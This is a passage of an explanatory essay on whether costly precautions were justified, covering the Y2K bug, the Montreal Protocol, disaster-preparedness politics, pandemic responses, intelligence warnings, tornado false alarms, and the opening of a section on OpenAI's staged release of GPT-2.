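From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. Most people assumed the programs would be obsolete before the century ended, but many were still running in the 1990s. On 1 January 2000, these programs would record the year as 00 and could treat it as 1900. A pension program that calculated ages by subtraction would give a person born in 1930 an age of −30 (00 − 30) instead of 70 (2000 − 1930).

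According to an article in The Conversation, the best repair was to rewrite the program to store all four digits of the year. Where memory was too limited, programmers made the program read 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s, which postponed the fault until the middle of the 21st century. Both repairs first required finding every date in every program. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on the preparations, told Slate that some companies stored and processed dates in hundreds of different ways.

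The worry grew when people realised the fault might also be in embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, aircraft and factory equipment. Owners could not reprogram these chips, so they had to replace any faulty ones. If many failed on the same night, breakdowns might spread from power stations to telephone networks and banks.

The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, an account of the US Air Force's preparations, calls the risk from chips "tiny but legitimate", because four things had to be true at once. The chip had to rely on a built-in date, the date had to contain the fault, the chip's job had to depend on the century (a sprinkler needs only the hour and the day), and its failure had to do serious damage elsewhere. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance of being true given the ones before it, one chip in 10,000 would meet all four, which would still be thousands of chips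 in a country with tens of millions. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, gives a simpler reason for thinking the chips were safe. A device usually loses the date when someone changes its battery, so one that depended on the date would already have failed.

The official estimate of Australia's spending was A$12 billion. Quiggin suspects this is too high, because the federal government, which prepared more thoroughly than most, put the cost of its own programme at A$544 million. Slate gives figures of about US$100 billion for the United States and US$300–500 billion for the world.

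Most of the faults that appeared at midnight were small. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, listed British birth certificates dated 1900, a New Zealand radio station that kept replaying the eleven o'clock news from New Year's Eve, and banks that charged customers for the same transaction every day. The worst case on its list was at the Pentagon, which could not process satellite intelligence for almost three hours because of a faulty repair.

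### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin first points out that people who had done little to prepare fared well. Italy's official year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on its critical systems. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries they thought unprepared, and partly did so. As midnight approached in New York, Europe's computers were clearly working. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs reopened in January with few problems.

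That comparison relies on the outcome, so a critic could accuse Quiggin of hindsight, but he also uses evidence from before 1 January 2000. Accounting programs handle future dates, and many organisations began their financial year 2000 during 1999, so the bug should have started causing failures that year. Gartner, a consulting firm, had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin reasons that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

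A quiet 1999 was good evidence against a catastrophe but poor evidence against a handful of failures. Suppose the fault was going to cause ten critical failures, each with a 35% chance of occurring in 1999. The chance that none would occur that year is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. With only three failures, the chance is 0.65³, or 27%. The calculation assumes that critical systems were as likely as others to fail early, which is doubtful. A payroll program that plans next year's holidays processes dates in 2000 during 1999, while a control system that reads only today's date doesn't process one until midnight on 31 December.

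Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". He is right about systems whose chance of failure was below the action threshold, which here is the cost of checking and repairing a system in advance divided by the full cost of letting it fail and repairing it then. Suppose a school would pay $5,000 to check its timetable software, and a failure in January would cost it $6,000. The school should pay for the check only if failure is more than 83% likely. If a power station would pay $50,000 to check a control system whose failure would cost $50 million, the check is worthwhile if the chance of failure is more than 0.1%. Quiggin makes an exception for "mission-critical" systems that have to run without interruption, such as an aircraft's navigation.

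Fix on failure also depends on having programmers free to make repairs. The Conversation's article argues that failures on a large enough scale would have made recovery difficult, since a firm whose payroll broke in the same week as everyone else's might wait a long time for a programmer. Quiggin thought failures would be spread over many months, because financial systems would meet the new year at different times. The events of 1999 supported him. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, cited surveys taken before the rollover in which over 70% of companies reported having already had date faults. The companies had evidently dealt with these faults, because the public knew about almost none of them.

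Quiggin cannot have formed his view in hindsight, because he published "Y2K bug may never bite" in the *Australian Financial Review* on 2 September 1999. But the evidence he calls decisive by mid-1999 was not available when the British government began paying to train small firms in 1997, or when President Clinton set up his council in February 1998. A quiet 1999 may suggest that the earlier spending was unneeded, but it can't make that spending unjustified. For those earlier years Quiggin has only general arguments, for example that organisations already coped with unreliable computers, and that leap years, which simple date programs also get wrong, had passed without reported trouble. These were good reasons to doubt the predictions of collapse, but a cautious manager in 1997 could still have wanted more evidence before leaving a payroll system as it was.

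### Was Italy really unprotected?

Defenders of the repairs say that work paid for by others also protected Italy and the small firms. When a software company fixes an accounting package, it can send the patch to every customer, including a shop in Naples whose owner has never heard of the bug. This is the main reply to the sceptics in The Conversation's article.

Quiggin gives two answers to the argument that Italy was protected by other countries' work. First, according to the official account, safety required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, and patches from abroad could not have replaced those checks in Italy. Second, if Italy could safely rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done the same and saved most of the A$12 billion it spent.

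Quiggin's first answer works well when applied to the checking of lifts and fax machines, and to the old programs that banks had written for themselves, which no outside supplier would patch. It has less force for software packages sold all over the world, and Quiggin mentions that Windows 98 needed minor fixes. His second answer is a strong criticism of Australia, but it doesn't extend to the whole world, because somebody had to write the patches.

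Others say that Italy was less exposed. Slate's article argues that America's systems were bigger and more complex, so more could have gone wrong there. Quiggin grants that this might explain why very poor countries with few computers had little trouble, but calls it absurd as an explanation for Italy. He adds that the official account implied that countries with older equipment should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old mainframe programs.

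The contrast between countries was also smaller than Quiggin suggests. He says only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response. But Slate cites experts who told a Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands, as well as Britain and Canada, had spent about as much per head as the United States. That leaves fewer unprepared countries to compare, although Italy is still one.

### Critical systems and everything else

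When Quiggin revisited the dispute in *Y2K*, twenty-five years after the event, several programmers disagreed with him in the comments. One had written software for laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland, and remembered finding faults that would have affected them. If all the blood-testing machines had stopped at once, urgent results would have been late and samples would have spoiled as the backlog grew. American utilities told the Senate that their repairs had prevented widespread failures, though they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and had an obvious reason to say so. In a two-day test at an air force base in Mississippi, staff found date faults even in systems that already counted as compliant.

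Quiggin told the programmers that they were confirming his point. He agreed that the repairs were important and successful in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He objected that everyone else got the same advice. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports, and it was advised to check even the microwave ovens.

The Air Force's experience supports him. Its staff ranked systems by importance, then found that their superiors wanted the least important checked as thoroughly as the rest. The people who ran one of these systems said they would use pencil and paper if it broke. Another unit spent months going through its inventory and had to find out whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant. Hindsight may have made some of these complaints harsher, but the staff had ranked the systems during the preparations, so their superiors knew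 at the time which ones hardly mattered.

Both sides can cite many of the remaining facts. The banks that charged customers repeatedly stopped once they installed a repair that had been available beforehand. A defender of early repairs can say that this is what an unrepaired fault does, and Quiggin can say that the banks fixed the fault once it caused a failure. He reads the President's Council's surveys as a sign that most small firms had successfully followed the policy he recommended, which was to fix systems when they failed.

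Nobody has shown how much of the money was spent on critical systems, so the amount wasted is unknown. Kappelman estimated that 80% to 90% of it was well spent, but Slate's writer questioned whether anyone could know if he was right. Quiggin's "most" is no better documented. The Australian government accounted for its programme in a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits, and the American council's final report was about 30 pages long. Quiggin now thinks the dispute will never be resolved. In his account, programmers remember a huge effort that worked, small firms remember a worry they could do little about, and sceptics remember being right but getting no credit.

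### Chlorine and ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, well above the height of most weather, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy this layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, foams and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, the gases last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The simplest of the reactions that follow are

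Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine is then unchanged and can repeat the process, so a small amount of it destroys a lot of ozone. The loss is much worse over Antarctica, because icy clouds form in the extreme cold, and reactions on their surfaces release chlorine from compounds that don't destroy ozone.

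Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, so the harm had already begun to appear when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol restricts CFCs and similar chemicals, and every country has since ratified it.

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. One hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. The global average in 1980 was about 310 units, and a place counts as part of the ozone hole when it has less than 220. The lowest reading over the South Pole was 92, in October 2006.

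### A world without controls

Nobody can observe what would have happened if CFCs had never been regulated, so Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated it in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They assumed that production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year. Their model calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together, because ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight. Losing ozone therefore changes temperatures and winds, which in turn affect how fast the remaining ozone disappears.

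In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The global average fell below 220 units, the current threshold for an ozone hole, shortly before 2040. Arctic ozone in April dropped from nearly 500 units to less than 100 by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

In the simulation, ozone lasted longest in the tropics, then fell almost to zero in the lower stratosphere there between 2052 and 2058. Newman and colleagues explain that the tropical air rose faster and cooled until the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole could start on airborne particles. These reactions destroyed ozone, so the air absorbed less sunlight and cooled further, which sped up the reactions.

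There are good reasons to trust the model's chemistry. When Newman and colleagues ran their model with the controls that governments actually adopted, chlorine declined by 0.8% a year, the same rate as in the atmosphere. A simpler model, built quite differently, gave very similar results for the years after 2000. Newman and colleagues also report that a separate 2008 study by Morgenstern and colleagues found much the same pattern of ozone losses.

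The growth rate is less certain, because it depends on what people would have done. At 3% a year, production would grow tenfold in the 78 years from 1987 to 2065. Increased sunburn alone would surely have led somebody to stop it before then. The simulation compares the treaty with never having any controls, so it probably overstates how much was gained by acting in 1987 rather than in, say, 2000.

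Even if the assumed growth rate is too high, the chemistry is still useful, because global ozone in the model fell roughly in proportion to a combined measure of chlorine and bromine. Without controls, this measure reached 11.5 parts per billion by 2020, compared with 3.8 in a projection with controls. With slower growth, it would have reached 11.5, with an ozone loss of about 17%, some years later.

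### Good and bad years for the hole

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor test of the treaty, as later measurements show. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of records, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

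The 2026 hole was large because of the weather, mainly an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole that kept the air inside it cold. Someone who saw only those two years might think that the treaty had stopped working. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. Chlorine over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since the 2000 peak. The hole was also shallower than earlier large ones, with a minimum of 105 Dobson units over the South Pole, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026).

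Sunburn would be an even worse measure of whether protecting the ozone layer worked. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026) reports that yearly doses of ultraviolet light in parts of Europe have risen by as much as 20% since 1995, although the ozone layer is recovering. Fewer clouds caused four fifths of that rise.

Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for the pattern of change a given cause should leave, to separate the treaty's effect from the weather's. Recovery will be slow. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

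The treaty left one large use of the restricted chemicals uncontrolled, which offers a further check on whether the controls worked. Factories may still use these chemicals as raw material for making others, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are holding back the recovery. Their conclusion, if correct, is what one would expect if the controls on other uses were causing the recovery.

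### What makes a counterfactual credible

Three kinds of evidence helped people estimate what would have happened without these precautions.

| Evidence | Year 2000 bug | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group without the precaution | Italy, small firms and schools, though patches may have protected them | None, because every country joined and all share one atmosphere |
| A tested mechanism | Tested in single programs, but not for a chain of failures across a country | Tested in laboratories, in the atmosphere and in models |
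| Measurements before and after | Very few: firms rarely reported faults, and nobody knew the normal rate of date errors | A Swiss record going back a century, and satellite records since 1979 |

Comparison groups are the most intuitive of these. If the next town on the river hired no crew and its streets stayed dry too, the resident who calls the flood watch a waste has a good argument. That argument fails if the crew cleared a culvert that drains both towns. Defenders of the computer repairs say patches worked the same way. A comparison group is useful only if it faced the same danger and the precaution didn't reach it.

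The ozone estimate is the more convincing of the two, although it has no comparison group, because scientists could measure a step between the precaution and the harm. The treaty cut production, chlorine in the stratosphere then fell at about the rate the model gave, and laboratory work had already shown that chlorine destroys ozone. The town could do something similar by recording how much water passed through the cleared culverts in January and asking an engineer where it would have gone if branches had blocked them.

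People could have gathered equally good evidence about the year 2000 bug, and more cheaply, because anyone can set a computer's clock to 1 January 2000, whereas nobody can run the atmosphere forward to 2065. One of the programmers who replied to Quiggin described testing payment systems this way on separate machines. A company could have run the same test on its unrepaired programs and recorded which failed, what each failure would have disrupted and how long the repair took. With such records from a few hundred organisations, an evaluator could have estimated the cost of fix on failure separately for payrolls, laboratories and power stations. The preparedness paradox was therefore partly avoidable here. The tests produced the evidence, but governments never collected it. Quiggin thinks this is natural when a policy that everyone has supported starts to look too expensive.

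Even if the Montreal Protocol was needed, whether it was justified depends on what governments knew in 1987. They had Molina and Rowland's mechanism and two years of argument about the ozone hole, but no simulation of 2065. They also had less reason to expect success than people now assume. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not thought the treaty would work as well as it has. Lower expectations of the treaty raised governments' action threshold.

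## Whether blame pushes officials towards too much or too little precaution

Officials considering a precaution also have to think about how others will judge them later. They have a reason to take too many precautions if the public blames them for disasters but rarely for waste, and too few if voters give them no credit for preventing a disaster. Quiggin thinks fear of blame led to overspending on the year 2000 bug. Healy and Malhotra (2009) conclude in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American elections encourage the federal government to prepare too little for natural disasters.

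### Why few managers argued for waiting

A manager who proposed leaving computers alone until they broke had little to gain from saving her employer money, and people might blame her for a later failure even if it had some other cause. Proposing to check everything carried almost no risk for a manager, who could credit the checks if January passed without trouble. Quiggin points out that society would have benefited from more scepticism, but a sceptic who turned out to be wrong would have personally faced many of the consequences.

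The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive. Quiggin says that American jurors have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly disregard a small risk, and the mock jurors in the Duluth drawbridge experiment were indeed harsh. The year 2000 bug was easy to explain to a jury, and unlike most software faults it could be fixed completely, though the repairs were expensive. Nobody sued firms for repairing too much, but Quiggin thinks that anyone who sued a firm whose systems failed after it skipped the repairs would almost certainly have won.

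He uses this to explain why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common, made the largest official efforts. That part of his argument is weaker, because Denmark and the Netherlands reportedly spent about as much per head as the United States, though they don't share its legal tradition.

Quiggin suggests appointing someone to argue against the consensus. The Catholic Church had such an official, known as the devil's advocate, who gathered evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all the popes since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin takes this as a sign that the office had held back canonisations, though John Paul may simply have wanted to create more saints. But Quiggin doubts that an official sceptic would have prevented the overspending on computer repairs.

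### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra collected federal spending records for more than 3,000 counties and separated disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared both kinds of spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for the storm, flood and earthquake damage recorded in each county. They also allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election, so they were in effect testing whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when the government had spent more than usual there.

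Healy and Malhotra found that raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. In a separate calculation, they estimated that raising relief by 1% nationwide, or about $122 million over an election cycle, would win about 4,500 more votes, at roughly $27,000 each. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The estimate was slightly negative, and even the top of a rough 95% confidence interval was less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

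Voters rewarded relief payments that went directly to individuals, but not relief spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending goes on shared projects, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them individually.

To estimate what voters were losing, Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles with the damage in the next one. A 1% increase in spending went with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about

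$49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. A flood wall keeps working after that, although it wears out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Assuming 4% interest and 6% wear a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 for each dollar spent.

Their $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a reported standard error that implies a 95% interval of roughly $1.60 to $13. They also warn that it is an average over past projects, and that the best unfunded project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even the low end of the interval is above $1, so the government was probably spending too little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

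### Voters may like prevention without noticing it

Healy and Malhotra inferred from the election results that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But when Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 American adults directly in a 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred the reverse (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

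Gilens and colleagues then described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Respondents said they would reward extra spending on either, but would reward prevention 3.3 times as much.

People may be more generous to an imaginary governor than to a real one who has raised their taxes. As a check, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Legislatures put eleven of these to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022, and nine passed, about the usual rate for measures of this type. The sample is small, and supporters of some measures may have waited for a recent disaster to help their campaign.

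The survey and the election results can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had spent, whereas real voters may never hear that a culvert upstream has been widened. They do hear about relief, because it follows a disaster already in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to tell voters about prevention work.

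Support for precautions also depends on what people are told about costs and benefits. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. They told some people the dam would cost $2 million and others $8 million or $14 million, and support fell as the price rose. In a separate experiment, telling people how well preparedness works made them more willing to pay for it. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

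### When each pressure is stronger

Both incentives can be expressed with the action threshold, C / (eL), where C is the cost of a precaution, e its effectiveness and L the avoidable loss. Suppose an official personally feels a share s of the cost, through complaints about taxes or a smaller budget for other things, and a share t of the loss, through blame if disaster strikes. The official will then want to act when

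p > (s / t) × C / (eL).

If s and t are equal, the official's threshold matches the town's, which was 6% for the flood watch. If the official feels the loss five times as keenly as the cost, the threshold drops to 1.2%, and the town will pay for watches that the forecast doesn't justify. The threshold rises to 30% if the official feels the cost five times as keenly as the loss, and the council will then turn down a watch when the forecast chance of a flood is 10%, even though that is above the town's own threshold.

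The managers Quiggin describes had little to lose by approving Y2K repairs, because their employer was paying, and they could easily be blamed for advising against them. The problem had a known date, so if systems had failed in January 2000, anyone looking for someone to blame could have found the memo that advised against repairs. Doctors who order unnecessary tests for fear of being sued are in a similar position.

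Politicians facing a flood risk are often in the reverse position. Residents see the cost of precautions in their taxes, and the flood may not come until somebody else is in office. But Healy and Malhotra doubt that this delay explains the voting pattern, because voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

Voters blame politicians for some bad luck. *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (Healy and Malhotra, 2010) found that voters punish the president's party for economic damage from tornadoes. But Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters in presidential and state elections from 1970 to 2006 reacted far more to what officials did about severe weather than to the damage itself. A politician who neglected the flood defences can therefore recover much of the lost support by responding well afterwards, whereas a manager whose payroll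 system failed in January 2000 would have had no comparable opportunity.

A recent disaster can temporarily reverse the politician's incentive. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the storm. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when pollsters asked for a single top concern, only 2% named flood protection. Part of that drop comes from the narrower question, but concern had probably faded too, as Healy and Malhotra argue.

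They also treat airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an exception to their findings, because passengers see it every time they fly. That visibility gave politicians an incentive to provide plenty of security, perhaps too much.

### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 American health officials found a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers. According to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, doctors had recorded two human infections with swine influenza in the previous two years, both in people who had been in close contact with pigs, and neither had spread beyond the family. The spread between recruits was therefore new and alarming. An advisory committee reviewed the findings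 on 10 March, and the government soon decided to vaccinate almost the whole population.

More than 40 million people had the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean at least 400 extra cases. Officials suspended the programme in December.

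The case for having a vaccine looks reasonable given what officials knew in March. Suppose they had put the chance of a pandemic at only 5%, and expected one to kill 100,000 Americans, half of whom a vaccine could save. The vaccine would then have saved an expected 2,500 lives, far more than the number of deaths officials would have expected from the side effect if they had known about it.

It is less clear whether they should have vaccinated everyone immediately. They could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Joseph Califano, who became the responsible cabinet secretary in January 1977, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to review the programme. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) mainly criticises experts for placing too much confidence in thin evidence, and officials for committing themselves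 to more in March than they needed to. Its closing chapter, *Reflections*, recommends deciding in advance when to reconsider such a programme. The southern hemisphere's winter, which passed without an outbreak of swine flu, would have been an obvious time to do so.

David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control in 1976, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, defended the original decision thirty years later. They argued that when lives are at stake, officials should prefer overreacting to underreacting. Stored vaccine takes weeks to distribute, and influenza can spread across a country in that time. Waiting would have been risky, though the risk seems smaller after a winter without cases than it did in March.

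The review probably influenced the next response. When another swine influenza virus appeared in 2009, American officials ordered a vaccine first and decided later whether to offer it. But the 1976 programme also damaged public trust. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a description of "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Some of that backlash must have come from the side effect and the programme's many administrative troubles, so it can't all be a reaction to a false alarm.

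### H1N1, 2009

The 2009 virus spread from Mexico and the United States to more than 30 countries within a few weeks. *Workshop Overview*, an account of the pandemic's effects, records that the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its alert to the highest level on 11 June and that President Obama declared a national emergency on 24 October. Governments bought large quantities of vaccine but had much left over because the illness was mild for most people.

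In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and governments of wasting public money and frightening people needlessly. Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. In 2011 a WHO review committee reported no evidence of wrongdoing. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had reviewed the 1976 programme with Neustadt. The committee did fault the WHO for failing to measure the pandemic's severity consistently and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also concluded that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic.

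Critics could fairly call some of the forecasts exaggerated, but epidemiologists later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The committee's point about severity explains much of the dispute, because the WHO's top alert level described how widely a virus had spread, while many people took it to mean that the virus was very deadly.

The WHO's next large test was the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which health authorities confirmed in March 2014. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, and an independent panel later criticised the delay. Some observers suspect that the criticism over H1N1 had made officials more reluctant to declare emergencies. This is plausible, but the WHO had also cut its emergency staff and was wary of upsetting the affected governments, so nobody can say how much the earlier criticism contributed.

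### Covid-19

In her November 2025 report on the government's decisions, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March, a week before the actual one, led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. It also said that earlier and milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

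Hallett acknowledged that ministers had to choose under extreme pressure, and at first without good data. To avoid judging by hindsight, she relied mainly on warnings that ministers already had, and found that they should have recognised a serious threat by the end of January. The figure of 23,000 deaths, by contrast, uses later knowledge of how fast the virus was spreading to estimate how many people died because of the delay. It would be the same whether the delay was careless or reasonable. Newspapers gave this figure the most attention, so many readers will have taken it as the measure of the government's fault.

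Other scholars think governments gave too little weight to the costs of restrictions. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that American officials set aside pre-pandemic plans that expressed doubt about how well closures would work and warned about their costs. This argument also avoids hindsight, since the plans already existed. They argue from outcomes too, noting that states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower death rates before vaccines arrived. That comparison is harder to interpret, because states differed in many other ways and people everywhere changed their behaviour without orders. In Britain, the economist David Miles and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that the costs of keeping the lockdown for three months had exceeded the benefits, even on generous assumptions about lives saved.

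These criticisms conflict less than they seem to. Hallett objects mainly to starting late, while Miles objects to continuing for so long. A government could have made both mistakes, since infections multiply before a late start and then take longer to bring down. Hallett and Miles do disagree about how to value the harm to people the virus was unlikely to kill, such as schoolchildren, and better forecasts would not settle that.

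It is too early to know how these verdicts will affect the response to the next pandemic, but Hallett's report gives British ministers good reason to fear acting late. American politicians acted without waiting for an inquiry. By September 2021 legislators in at least 26 states had passed laws that limited public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News, so health officials in those states may no longer have the power to act early.

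### Blamed for missing a threat, then for imagining one

American intelligence agencies faced opposite complaints within a few years. After the September 2001 attacks, critics said they had failed to connect the available clues. When no weapons of mass destruction were found after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, critics said they had read too much into weak clues. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency criticised for missing a threat requires less evidence before issuing a warning. It then issues more false alarms, gets a reputation for them, and demands more evidence again until it misses another threat.

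Raising or lowering the standard does not improve the agency's judgement. Suppose analysts assess 200 authoritarian governments, 100 about to collapse and 100 stable. They score each one for signs of trouble and warn about those above a cut-off. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap because some stable governments look shaky and some that are about to collapse look stable. With a moderate overlap, the results might be as follows.

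| | Collapses the analysts warn of | Collapses they miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 89 | 11 | 40 |
| High cut-off | 60 | 40 | 11 |
| Analysts better at telling the groups apart | 89 | 11 | 11 |

Politicians push the agency towards the low cut-off after a missed collapse and back towards the high one after an embarrassing false alarm. Only better analysis can reduce both misses and false alarms at once, as in the last row. Tetlock and Mellers fear that blame makes better analysis less likely, because managers who expect criticism whatever happens will prefer to hide their forecasting record rather than measure it.

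Reforms can provoke the next round of blame in other ways too. After 2001, reviewers urged agencies to share information, and many did so through a common network, SIPRNet. In 2010 a soldier at a remote outpost in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from it and gave them to WikiLeaks. People had criticised the CIA for staying off the network, but after the leak that decision looked wise.

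Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to state probabilities and score the accuracy of many forecasts, so that politicians can see whether it is improving. They also want critics to agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. Politicians would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack, a choice that depends on their values as well as the evidence.

The ping-pong account is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers present their curves as speculation and do not measure how far any agency moved its cut-off. The misjudgement about Iraq had other possible causes, including political pressure and unreliable informants, so it would be rash to treat it as simply a reaction to blame for the September 2001 attacks.

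### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Officials often justify waiting by saying that people will stop listening after too many false alarms. American tornado warnings are a good test of this claim, because about three quarters have been false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from thousands of American tornadoes in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for the strength of the tornado and the population in its path, among other things, but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

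Surveys of what people did after a warning have given mixed evidence on whether false alarms make them less likely to act. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other protective action. But residents' beliefs about the false-alarm rate bore little relation to the real rate, which makes it hard to explain how the real rate could have influenced them. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported that four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States showed no link between a county's real false-alarm rate and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

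A modest "cry wolf" effect is therefore possible but not well established. It probably depends on how much people lose by acting on a false alarm. A family that shelters from a tornado in a hallway for fifteen minutes loses very little, while a farmer in southern Africa who planted less in 1998 because of a drought forecast lost part of a harvest. Evidence about tornadoes may so underestimate how people react to a false alarm that led to an evacuation or a lockdown.

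The river town's threshold for the flood watch could be nearer 6% or 9.6%, depending on the size of this effect. A council with a forecast of 8% would need to know which before it cited "warning fatigue" as a reason not to pay for the watch.

Forecasters can also reduce false alarms without waiting for stronger evidence. Until 2007, the US National Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties. It now draws each warning around the storm's expected path, so people elsewhere in the county are no longer told to take shelter.

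## Verdicts on precautions that AI companies have taken

Forecasters can check tornado warnings against thousands of tornadoes, but AI companies have issued only a handful of warnings about their own models, so people tend to judge each one separately, usually by what happened next. The longest-running argument is about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not fully release until November.

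### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for a page or more by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. About half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

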